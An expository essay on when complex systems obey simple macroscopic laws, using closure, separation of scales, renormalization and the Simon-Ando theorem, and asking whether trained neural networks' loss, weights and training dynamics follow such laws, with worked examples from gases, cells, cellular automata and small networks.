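# When complex systems follow simple large-scale laws, and whether trained neural networks do

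## Background: large-scale laws and trained networks

A macroscopic law is a stable relation among a few quantities that describe a system as a whole, and applying it requires no knowledge of the individual parts. The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, its temperature T and the amount of gas n (R is a constant). Four litres of air at room temperature contain about 10^23 molecules, far too many to list their positions and speeds, but the law gives the pressure from V, T and n alone.

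A living cell contains far fewer molecules, yet no comparable law predicts its behaviour from them. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI, raise the same problem. The largest have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers disagree about how much of a network's behaviour a few large-scale quantities can describe.

### The gas and the cell

The microscopic state of a system is the full description of its parts. For a gas of N molecules, this description takes 6N numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. A macroscopic variable is a quantity computed from many parts at once, such as temperature. Each microscopic state fixes exactly one macroscopic state, but many microscopic states can share the same macroscopic state (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, 2023). For example, exchanging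 the positions and momenta of two molecules changes the microscopic state but not the macroscopic one.

The gas law can be derived in a few lines from the motion of the molecules. Suppose the gas fills a cubic box of side L, and a molecule of mass m approaches one wall at speed v_x. When it bounces, it transfers momentum 2mv_x to the wall, and it returns to the same wall after 2L/v_x, so the average force it exerts on the wall is mv_x²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure, P = Nm⟨v_x²⟩/V, where the angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. If the motion has no preferred direction, ⟨v_x²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, and so PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3. The last step identifies temperature with average kinetic energy through (3/2)kT = (1/2)m⟨v²⟩, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The right-hand side then becomes NkT, which equals nRT.

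The derivation of PV = nRT reduces the 6N numbers that describe the molecules' positions and velocities to a single average. As Goshen College's *Kinetic theory of gases* points out, it does not require knowing the distribution of the molecules' speeds, only that this distribution stays the same over time. It does require some assumptions about the molecules, including, according to the University of Rochester's *Kinetic Theory of Gases*, that the interactions between them are very weak. That assumption fails in a dense gas or a liquid, and so does PV = nRT.

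Nobody has found such a shortcut for the cell. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the complete life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists had pared down to fewer than 500 genes. Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the team had to account for every gene, protein, RNA molecule and chemical reaction in the cell. Simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days of computing, and the length of the simulated cycles was, on average, within two minutes of the real cell's. A cell's life cycle can therefore be predicted, but so far only by simulating the cell's parts.

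The number of parts does not explain why the bacterium is far harder to predict than the gas, since the gas has vastly more parts. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* presents a model of the same bacterium at half its diameter, with 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules. The full cell has eight times the volume, so at the same density it would contain about 340,000 molecules, not counting water and the substances that the model omits.

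A law also requires more than a macroscopic variable. It must predict something from the macroscopic description alone, either the value of another macroscopic variable or the course of events. Any system has macroscopic variables, because one can average anything, including the house numbers in a city, but that average predicts nothing of interest. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) studies a model of brain cells whose connections keep a temporary trace of past activity. The share of cells active at a given moment is a large-scale description of this model, but it does not determine its own future (it lacks closure). Two copies with the same cells active but different traces in their connections generally go on to behave differently.

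### Weaver's three kinds of problem

The American mathematician Warren Weaver gave an influential early account of where such laws apply. His *Science and Complexity* (1948) divided scientific problems into those of simplicity, disorganized complexity and organized complexity. Problems of simplicity involve two variables, or at most three or four, and Weaver wrote that they occupied physics from the seventeenth century to the end of the nineteenth.

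Weaver introduced disorganized complexity with the example of a billiard table. Classical mechanics can easily predict the motion of one ball, and can predict the motion of two or three with much more work. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation becomes unmanageable, although it requires no new principle. But with millions of balls on a large table, "the problem now becomes easier". Nobody can trace a particular ball, but statistical methods can usefully answer other questions, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second, or how far a ball travels on average before another one hits it. These answers become more precise as the number of balls grows.

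The statistics work only because the balls move in a "helter-skelter" way. Suppose instead that someone lines the balls up parallel to one rail and sends them all off exactly at right angles to the line. Their paths are parallel, so they never hit one another, and they never touch two of the four rails. A formula for the collision rate that assumes random motion now gives the wrong answer, and would still be wrong with a million more balls in the row. The row may well obey a simple law, because if all the balls start at the same speed, the motion of one gives the motion of the rest. But that is a problem of simplicity again, and the law doesn't depend on averaging.

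Statistical methods also don't need a theory of the individual event. In another of Weaver's examples, a life insurance company doesn't know when a given customer will die but still has dependable figures for how often deaths occur. Those figures depend on the deaths being largely unrelated, so an epidemic can make them unreliable in a way that a bad year for heart disease does not.

Organized complexity covers problems in which a sizable number of factors are "interrelated into an organic whole". Weaver's examples were why an evening primrose opens when it does, what ageing is in biochemical terms, and what the price of wheat depends on. He placed these problems between those with a handful of variables and those with an astronomical number, but he thought the number of variables mattered less than their organization. He expected progress to come from electronic computers and interdisciplinary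 teams. The simulation of the minimal cell fits that forecast rather well.

Weaver's division is rough. A crystal is highly organized, yet it obeys simple laws of elasticity and heat. "Disorganized" therefore needs to be replaced by conditions that can be stated and checked one at a time, of which four are the most important. Separation of scales means that the details vary over much shorter times or lengths than the whole does. A molecule of air, for example, collides billions of times a second, while the pressure in a room drifts over hours. Weak coupling means that each part has little effect on any other over short times, as in the large random networks of *Universality in randomly connected neural networks* (2026), where the combined influence of all the other neurons may overwhelm that of any single one. Self-averaging means that one large sample gives nearly the same value as the average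 over many samples, and that the difference shrinks as size grows. *Field-theoretic approach to compartmental neuronal networks* (2025) uses this assumption to describe a single large network by averaging over many random ones. Symmetry means that some change to the parts, such as exchanging two molecules in a gas, leaves the behaviour of the whole unchanged.

### What a neural network consists of

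An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs. Their weights form a matrix W with one row per neuron, so the layer turns a list of inputs x into φ(Wx), where φ is the nonlinear function.

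Most current language models are transformers, which alternate layers of this kind with attention layers. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the width of the network. Each layer then computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. McCormick (2025) describes the entire process as additive, since the final vector is the initial vector plus the sum of all the layers' contributions.

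The layers of neurons, or feedforward layers, process each token separately. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and each has several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head assigns shares that add up to one to that token and the tokens before it, based on how well their vectors match. It then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their shares and adds the result to the token's residual stream.

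Before each layer, a normalization step typically rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size, so the layer responds to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its length. This slightly complicates the additive picture, because each contribution to the sum also changes the number by which the network divides the sum. One very large contribution therefore shrinks all the others.

A small model in *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) has 330,567,680 weights and about 98,000 neurons, a quarter of which are used to process any one token. Its width is 1,024, and it has six blocks, each with one feedforward layer and one attention layer with 16 heads.

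Training begins with random initialization, which commonly means drawing each weight independently from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. Wider networks need a narrower distribution, because otherwise a neuron's sum over its random inputs would grow with the number of inputs. The loss L is a number that measures how badly the network performs on a set of examples. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. Test loss is the same quantity computed on examples not used in training.

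Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step replaces θ, the list of all the weights, with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the examples, and engineers have refined the rule in many ways.

The list θ is the microscopic state of the network, as the 6N positions and momenta are for the gas, and gradient descent is its equation of motion. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that nothing in this process is hidden. Researchers know the equation exactly and can record every weight at every step, which no biologist can do with the molecules of a cell. But like someone who knows the rules of collision and is watching fifteen billiard balls, they cannot carry the calculation through.

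Apart from the loss, many of the macroscopic variables that researchers measure are properties of the weight matrices. For a layer with matrix W, they compute the product WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. An eigenvector of this product is a direction v that the product only rescales, so that WᵀWv = λv, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying an input of length one along v by W gives a vector whose squared length is λ, so W amplifies directions with large eigenvalues and suppresses those with small ones. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (0, ½), the eigenvalues are 9 and ¼.

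The spectrum is the set of these eigenvalues. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 weights but only 1,024 eigenvalues, each of which depends on the whole matrix. A histogram condenses the eigenvalues further. Two large matrices filled with independent random weights from the same bell-shaped distribution have almost the same histogram, even though their individual weights differ. Similarly, two boxes of gas can have the same temperature even though their individual molecules move differently.

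### Which quantities could obey laws

Simon and colleagues observe that the quantities in deep learning that follow laws most closely are typically aggregates over many weights and examples. The best-known is test loss, which falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of training data and the training compute. They also warn that most macroscopic statistics obey no simple general law, or seem to obey none until they are plotted against the right quantity. In *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether any laws predict how a few macroscopic variables evolve during the training of a network with billions or trillions of weights, and what general conditions such laws would have to meet.

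The billiard table example suggests why it isn't obvious whether trained networks follow simple large-scale laws. A network's weights are initially independent random draws. Each step of gradient descent then adjusts every weight according to an error that depends on all the others. After many steps the weights are no longer independent, and a network that can translate a sentence is presumably quite organized. Simon and colleagues expect there to be both a physics of deep learning, which mainly studies aggregates, and a biology, which studies the mechanisms inside particular trained networks.

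How much physics can explain about a trained network depends on the quantity. We can ask whether the network's loss, the spectra of its weight matrices, the size of the values in its residual stream, and its attention weights each follow a simple law. If one does, we can ask whether the law rests on separation of scales, weak coupling, self-averaging or symmetry, or on structure created by training.

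## When large-scale variables predict their own future

A few macroscopic variables can obey a law of their own only if all microscopic states with the same values of those variables give them the same rate of change. This property is called closure, and a system can achieve it through separation of scales, weak coupling, self-averaging or symmetry.

For example, suppose drag slows each particle in a fluid in proportion to its speed, so that dv/dt = −cv for some constant c. Averaging over the particles gives d⟨v⟩/dt = −c⟨v⟩, so the average speed alone determines how fast it falls. If drag instead grows with the square of the speed, as it does for fast objects in air, the average speed falls at the rate c⟨v²⟩. Two particles with speeds 2 and 2 have the same average speed as two with speeds 1 and 3, but ⟨v²⟩ is 4 for the first pair and 5 for the second. The average speed therefore falls faster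 for the second pair, so knowing the average speed isn't enough to predict how it will change.

To state the requirement in general, let θ be the microscopic state and dθ/dt = F(θ) its equation of motion. Let z = Π(θ) be the list of macroscopic variables, where the function Π computes them from the parts. By the chain rule, z changes at the rate DΠ(θ)F(θ), where the matrix DΠ(θ) lists how strongly each macroscopic variable responds to each part. The variables close if

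DΠ(θ₁)F(θ₁) = DΠ(θ₂)F(θ₂) whenever Π(θ₁) = Π(θ₂).

Wang and colleagues prove that, for smooth variables, this condition holds exactly when some function G satisfies dz/dt = G(z). This equation is the macroscopic law. With it, one can compute future values of z from its current value, without knowing θ.

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) defines closure for systems with randomness in terms of information. Macroscopic variables are closed if an observer who knows their past can't predict their future any better by also knowing the past of every part. This definition is slightly more lenient because it allows past values. For example, a steadily moving object's present position doesn't determine its next position, but its last two positions do. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives equilibrium thermodynamics and fluid dynamics as examples of this kind of closure.

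The four conditions make the discarded details irrelevant in different ways. With separation of scales, the details quickly settle into a state that z determines. With weak coupling, each part responds to the combined effect of many others, so an average can replace them. With self-averaging, nearly all microscopic states with the same z give nearly the same rate of change. Under a symmetry, states that differ only by a change such as swapping two parts give exactly the same rate.

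A set of variables can be closed without being useful. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that if we lump all microscopic states into a single macroscopic state, we can correctly predict that the system will stay in it. At the other extreme, the full list θ is always closed. A useful law needs a closed set of variables that is much smaller than θ and still determines something of interest.

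### A network with two weights

Wang and colleagues illustrate how closure fails with a network that has only two weights, a and w, and the output u = aw. The desired output is 2, and the loss is ½(u − 2)². In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates da/dt = −(u − 2)w and dw/dt = −(u − 2)a. By the product rule, the output then changes at the rate

du/dt = −K(u − 2), where K = a² + w².

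Wang and colleagues call K the learning operator. It converts the error into the rate at which the output changes. For a network with N outputs, K is an N-by-N matrix. Under ordinary gradient descent, it is better known as the neural tangent kernel.

The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give the output 1. But K is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second, so the second network's output initially rises more than twice as fast. Nobody could predict this difference from the output alone, so the output doesn't close. Another theorem by Wang and colleagues generalizes the example by showing that a network's outputs obey their own equation, whatever the loss, only if all networks with the same outputs also have the same learning operator.

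Adding K to the list of variables gives a closed system, because differentiating K = a² + w² gives dK/dt = −4u(u − 2), which depends only on u. But this system has two macroscopic variables, as many as the weights they replace.

K can be eliminated, because the two equations imply that K² − 4u² never changes during training. This quantity equals (a² − w²)², so it is 0 for the first network and about 14 for the second. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) uses conserved quantities of this kind to eliminate variables. If λ is the initial value of a² − w², then K = √(λ² + 4u²), and the equation for u contains only u and the constant λ. But networks with different λ obey different laws. As the output approaches 2, K approaches 4 in the first network and about 5.5 in the second, so the second still closes its remaining error faster.

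This trick works exactly in few larger networks. In *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, Tao (2026) studied linear networks whose single hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output. The product of the two weight matrices determines what such a network computes. If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous random distribution, this product obeys a closed equation that works for every smooth loss with probability one when the network has a single input and a single output, and with probability zero otherwise. This result doesn't rule out an approximate law, or an exact one for a particular loss.

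Marcotte and colleagues obtain closed equations that hold for a much wider range of initial weights in networks with ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. But their variables include products of the weights entering and leaving each hidden neuron, so the number of variables still grows with the network's width.

### Fifteen variables for 720 weights

Wang and colleagues also found a case with large savings. The network has one input x, one output and 240 hidden neurons. Neuron i computes wᵢx + bᵢ, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by aᵢ. The network's output is the average of these values over all neurons. Each neuron has three parameters, so θ has 720 entries. The training data consist of a target for each of the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

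A neuron is on at a training input if wᵢx + bᵢ is positive there, and otherwise contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues sort the neurons into groups according to which of the three inputs turn them on. All neurons in a group then obey the same equations:

da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa.

Here p and q depend only on the network's current errors at the inputs where the group is on. The average of aw over the group therefore changes at the rate p⟨a² + w²⟩ + q⟨wb⟩, which contains only other averages over the same group. Five averages form a closed set: ⟨aw⟩, ⟨ab⟩, ⟨wb⟩, ⟨a² + w²⟩ and ⟨a² + b²⟩. They also determine the output at the training inputs, and hence the errors. The neurons in this network fell into three groups, so there are 15 variables.

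Wang and colleagues separately solved the 720 equations for the weights and the 15 equations for the averages, starting from matching initial values. The outputs agreed to about 10^-13, close to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. A standard approximation that holds the learning operator at its initial value became steadily less accurate because the operator changed during training.

The 15 equations are valid only while no neuron switches on or off at a training input. A neuron that switches joins another group, and updating the group averages would then require its individual values of a, w and b, which can't be calculated from the averages. No neuron switched during the simulation, but more training data would make switching harder to avoid. More data would also require more variables. N inputs on a line can divide the active neurons into as many as 2N − 1 groups, so a thousand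 inputs could require almost 10,000 averages.

The result also depends on the shape of the ReLU, which is made of straight pieces. It extends to other functions of this kind, with up to eight averages per group, but Wang and colleagues don't claim a comparable closure for smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models.

The number of variables does not depend on the number of neurons. For a given set of groups, a network with a million neurons would follow the same equations as one with 240, and width would affect the averages only through their initial values. If the neurons' initial weights are independent random draws within fixed bounds, an initial average over m neurons typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to m^(−1/2).

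These initial differences could grow during training, but a third theorem bounds their growth. If the initial values and equations of ever wider networks approach a limit, so do their trajectories over any fixed period. The bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the period, so it is of little use for long training runs. Wang and colleagues checked the prediction on networks with 60 to 1,920 neurons, using 36 random starts for each width. On log-log plots against width, the initial deviation of the averages had a slope of −0.49, and the largest deviation of the output had a slope of −0.50.

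### The choice of observable

The 15 averages determine the network's output at the three training inputs, but generally not at any other input. Predicting the output everywhere is much harder. The graph of the output against x is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Each neuron produces one kink, at the point where it switches on or off. Each kink has a position and a change of slope, and changing any one of these numbers alters the function in a way that changing the rest cannot reproduce.

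The second part of the third theorem shows that there must be at least as many macroscopic variables as there are independent ways in which the observable responds to changes in the weights. For m neurons whose kinks lie at different points and each bend the graph, this number is 2m. A 240-neuron network of this kind therefore needs at least 480 variables to reproduce the whole function, compared with 720 for the full microscopic state.

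Whether a network follows a simple law thus depends on what one wants to predict. Predicting the outputs at a few inputs may take very few variables, even if predicting the whole function takes hundreds. Test loss, a single number, might also follow a simple law when the network's function does not. The lower limit on the number of variables applies only to reproducing the function exactly. If a small error is acceptable, a smooth curve can often replace hundreds of small kinks.

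Shalizi and Moore reached a similar conclusion about thermodynamics. They propose starting with the quantities one wants to predict and adding variables until the set predicts its own future. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on earlier fields as well as the current one. Adding the current magnetization removes the need for this history, much as adding K completed the description of the two-weight network. Once the observer chooses what to predict, the system's dynamics determine which other variables are necessary.

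This also explains how two theories of the same fluid can both be right. Thermodynamics predicts totals for the whole system, while hydrodynamics needs many more variables because it predicts local densities.

### Exact laws for automata that are hard to predict

A system can have a closed description even when its details are very hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld demonstrated this in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, using rows of black or white cells. At each step, a rule sets every cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random, and for some there may be no way to find the state after a million steps much faster than by carrying out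 every step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a function P that assigns a single colour to each block. They required that

P(f^T(a)) = g(P(a)) for every initial row a,

where f^T stands for T steps of the original rule and g for one step of a new rule that acts on the blocks. Running the original rule and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as summarizing first and then running the new rule. This is closure for a system that moves in steps. P did not have to be an average, and for short blocks they could try every possible function that assigns one of two colours.

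Rule 146 is one of the random-looking rules. It makes a cell black if all three cells in its neighbourhood were black, or if the only black cell was one of the outer two. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all its cells were black. When updated every three steps, the blocks follow rule 128, a very simple rule that makes a block black only if it and both its neighbours were black before.

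One can check this by working backwards. Under rule 146, a run of three or more black cells can arise only from a black run two cells longer at the previous step. An all-black block of three cells therefore requires a run of five black cells one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Those nine cells are the block and its two neighbouring blocks.

The law is exact, even though the details it ignores strongly affect individual cells. Changing the pattern inside a block that isn't fully black can alter cells over an ever wider region, but unless the change makes that block fully black, it never affects the colour of any block. However, the law covers very little. It predicts how large black regions shrink from their edges, but nothing about the random-looking pattern around them.

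Israeli and Goldenfeld found closed descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, and suspected that they failed with the other 16 because of limited computing power. Many rules have several valid descriptions that capture different aspects of the same pattern. Some of the successes are trivial, however. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. Yet it has a closed description that marks only blocks with the sequence white-black-white-black-white. The rule never produces this sequence, so no blocks are marked after the start. The count of 240 therefore shows that closure is common among these automata, but not that the closed variables are usually worth knowing.

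### Approximate closure

A few variables in a large trained network may predict their own future approximately and for a limited time, though exact closure is probably too much to expect. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt analysed an example in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026). They trained a network with one wide hidden layer to reproduce the output of a target network with the same shape and fixed random weights. The overlap between a hidden neuron in one network and a hidden neuron in the other measures how similar their incoming weights are. With 400 hidden neurons in each network, there are 160,000 overlaps.

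Early in training, the overlaps follow a bell-shaped distribution fully determined by its mean and spread. The average overlap and the average squared overlap then approximately determine their own future values. Zhou and colleagues track these averages both between the two networks and among the neurons of the trained network, and the resulting equations predict the loss accurately until it reaches a plateau.

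The approximation fails when individual neurons in the trained network start to match individual neurons in the target. Some overlaps become far larger than they would be under a bell curve, so the averages no longer determine the rest of the distribution, and the loss drops below the predicted plateau. Zhou and colleagues found no small closed set of variables for this later stage, but they could estimate when it begins. In simulations with a fixed learning rate, the number of training steps before it began grew roughly as the width raised to a power of 2.5 or more, with the exponent depending on the nonlinear function. For a quadratic function, this stage never occurs, and the equations remain accurate until the loss reaches zero.

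In *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, Chorin and Stinis examine the more general case where the discarded variables continue to affect the ones that are kept. The natural approach of averaging over the discarded variables usually fails for systems that change over time. In one example, they take two coupled oscillators, keep one, and average over the other. The averaged equation predicts that the remaining oscillator will swing forever, but its average motion over many runs dies away because its initial position and speed gradually lose their predictive value.

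Correcting such an equation generally requires adding a random term and a memory term, which depends on earlier values of the variables kept. The result is much less convenient than dz/dt = G(z). Averaging alone works approximately in some special cases, including some where the discarded variables change much faster than those kept.

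## Separation of scales

If the discarded variables change much faster than the ones kept, they can settle before the kept variables have moved noticeably. The kept variables then obey an approximate equation of their own. For example, suppose a slow variable y and a fast variable x change at the rates

dy/dt = −x and dx/dt = −100(x − y²).

The second equation pulls x towards y², and more than 99% of any initial difference disappears within 0.05 units of time. From then on, y² can replace x in the first equation, which gives a closed law for y, dy/dt = −y².

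The law is slightly wrong because y keeps moving and x always lags a little behind it. When y is 1, x is about 1.02, so y falls about 2% faster than the law predicts. The law becomes more accurate as the gap between the two time scales widens. With 1,000 in place of 100, the error would be about 0.2%.

The fast variables can keep changing as long as their distribution quickly becomes steady. Molecules in a gas, for example, never stop colliding, but the distribution of their speeds soon settles.

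### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems whose parts form groups, with strong links inside each group and very weak links between groups. Their result, usually called the Simon-Ando theorem, is that each group behaves in the short run approximately as if the others didn't exist, while in the long run the system behaves approximately like a much smaller one with a single variable for each group. The approximation becomes exact as the links between groups approach zero.

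A system that jumps at random among four states shows how this works. The states form two pairs, A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. At each step, the system switches to the other state in its pair with probability 0.4, moves to the matching state in the other pair with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays where it is. If it starts in A1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Steps | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
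|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The table of transition probabilities has the eigenvalues 1, 0.98, 0.2 and 0.18. The first corresponds to the total probability, which never changes. Each step multiplies the difference between the pairs by 0.98 and the two kinds of imbalance within the pairs by 0.2 and 0.18. After five steps, less than 0.1% of the imbalance within the pairs remains, but about 90% of the difference between them does. That difference takes about 30 more steps to fall to half its original size.

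*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same two stages for groups of any size. First, the proportions inside each group stop depending on where in the group the system started. Then each group's share drifts towards its final value, while the proportions inside each group stay the same.

If m is the probability of being in pair A, its next value is 0.99m + 0.01(1 − m). This law is exact from the first step because every state has the same probability of leaving its pair. The position within the pair therefore never matters, and the exactness doesn't depend on the gap.

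To see what the gap contributes, suppose that A1 and B1 leave their pair with probability 0.02 and that A2 and B2 never do. Now m alone isn't enough to predict the next step, because a system that starts in A1 may leave at once and one that starts in A2 can't. But after about five steps, a system still in pair A is almost equally likely to be in A1 or A2, wherever it started, and leaves the pair with a probability of about 0.01 per step. The old law therefore works well from any starting state. The starting state still has a small lasting effect, as the difference between the pairs stays about 5% smaller after a start in A1 than after a start in A2. This effect would be much larger if leaving a pair were as quick as switching within it.

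### Renormalization

Some systems have no gap between scales because they vary on every scale at once. A magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetization contains aligned regions of all sizes, from a few atoms up to the size of the sample. Physicists call such a state a critical point and study it with renormalization, which removes detail a little at a time.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of renormalization into two parts. Coarse-graining averages out the finest details, and rescaling then changes the units so that the coarser description can be compared with the original. Repeating the step shows which parameters grow and which shrink.

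A long list of independent random numbers from the same distribution gives a simple example. Adding the numbers in pairs coarse-grains the list, and dividing each sum by √2 rescales it so that the spread stays the same. Each round multiplies the mean by √2, divides the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) by √2, and halves the excess kurtosis, which compares the weight of the extremes with that of a bell curve. After ten rounds, the mean is 32 times larger, the skewness 32 times smaller and the excess kurtosis 1,024 times smaller, provided that all three were finite to begin with.

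Parameters that grow, like the mean, are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. If the mean is zero, the distribution approaches a bell curve, which is called a fixed point because further rounds leave it unchanged. Many different distributions approach the same fixed point, so someone who sees only the sums can ignore most of the differences between the original distributions.

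The same procedure works for the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each cell of a grid points up or down, and neighbouring cells tend to point the same way, more strongly at low temperatures. Coarse-graining replaces each block of three by three cells with a single cell that takes the majority direction, then shrinks the picture by a factor of three. Slightly above the critical temperature, cells might tend to point the same way over distances of up to about 27 cells. This distance, the correlation length, falls to about nine cells after one round, three after two and one after three. Further rounds produce noise in which every cell is practically independent. Well beyond the correlation length, there is again a gap between scales, and averages behave simply.

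At the critical temperature, the correlation length of an infinite grid is infinite, and it remains infinite when divided by three. Once the irrelevant parameters have shrunk, each round produces a picture with the same statistics as the one before. This property, scale invariance, leads to a simple law without a gap. It requires that doubling the distance r between two cells multiply their correlation C(r) by the same factor at every distance, and likewise for any other change of scale. An exponential such as e^(−r/10) doesn't meet this requirement, since it falls by a factor of about 3 between distances 10 and 20 but by a factor of about 22,000 between 100 and 200. Only power laws, r^(−p), do. In the two-dimensional Ising model p is ¼, so each doubling of the distance reduces the correlation by 16%.

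The exponent is the same for many materials because the details that distinguish them are irrelevant parameters. Physicists call this universality. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, note that the Ising model near its critical point also describes density fluctuations where a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Universality does not extend to the critical temperature, which depends on the details. Self-averaging, another of the four conditions, can also fail at critical points.

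### Why few parameters survive

Machta and colleagues measured how parameters lose their influence under coarse-graining. They used the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the probabilities of observations change when the parameters change. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters. The observations depend strongly on combinations with large eigenvalues, which can therefore be estimated from little data, and hardly at all on those with small eigenvalues.

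In their first model, particles hop along a line of sites. At each step, a particle stays where it is or jumps up to three sites in either direction, so the model has seven parameters, one for each possible move. After one step, one can infer all seven equally well from the particles' positions. After several steps, the eigenvalues differ by many orders of magnitude. The rate at which particles appear or disappear matters most, followed by their average drift and then by how fast they spread. The remaining combinations of parameters, which control properties such as skewness, matter less and less. This explains why one can't infer the shape of a water molecule from how fast particles spread in water, and why one can predict the spreading without knowing the shape.

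The second was an Ising model with 13 parameters on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical temperature. Machta and colleagues looked at fewer and fewer of the cells, starting with the black squares of a checkerboard. Two combinations of parameters, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of an external magnetic field, remained about as easy to estimate as before. The eigenvalues of the others shrank by a roughly constant factor at each stage. Although the fluctuations at a critical point have no gap between scales, the observer still needs to look at distances much larger than one cell for the irrelevant parameters to become small.

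Machta and colleagues found similar spectra in models with no obvious short and long scales, including a neural network and a model of a signalling pathway in cells. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten. Most parameter combinations therefore hardly affect the predictions, but no clear cutoff separates them from the ones that matter.

*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes between compressing a system's parameters, which is possible when only a few combinations of them affect its behaviour, and compressing its states, which is possible when a coarse description predicts its future. A neural network whose parameters can be compressed may still not follow a law in a few variables as it trains, because a change in its weights can leave its output unchanged but affect how fast it learns, as in the network with two weights.

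### Training at the edge of stability

The best evidence for a gap in neural networks comes from the path the weights take during training. The loss curves more in some directions than in others. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, S, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

For a loss of ½Sx², gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step. If η is 0.01 and S is 190, this factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks. If S is 210, the factor is −1.1, so x still changes sign but grows. The threshold between shrinking and growing is S = 2/η, which is 200 here.

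Training can continue after the sharpness passes this threshold. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this in an image-processing transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss rose. The sharpness then dropped below 200, and the swings died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

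The sharpness drops because the loss isn't exactly quadratic. When the weights are a distance x from the centre of the swing, the gradient contains the extra term ½x²∇S, where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. This term is the same for x and −x, so it doesn't cancel as the weights swing from side to side. Gradient descent therefore lowers the sharpness as well as the loss, and wider swings make the sharpness fall faster.

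Cohen and colleagues assumed that the swings are fast compared with the rest of training and averaged over them. With a single steep direction, the averaged weights w follow the equation

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average of x². They set σ² to the only value that holds the sharpness at 2/η. No other property of the swings appears in the equation, which they call the central flow. In their experiments, it stayed close to the actual path of the weights, while the usual equation without the σ² term drifted away from it.

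In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) derived the central flow from an explicit gap between time scales. He considered a loss shaped like a valley with steep walls and a floor whose gentle slope is proportional to a small number ε. Training then has three time scales. The weights jump from one wall to the other at each step, the sharpness rises and falls over about ε^(−1/2) steps, and the weights move along the valley over about 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the path of the weights approaches the central flow.

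Berthier presents this derivation as strong evidence rather than a proof, and gives an example where the prediction fails. If nothing pushes the weights sideways, they can settle so close to the centre of the valley that the swings take a long time to build up. The sharpness then climbs far past the threshold, and training diverges.

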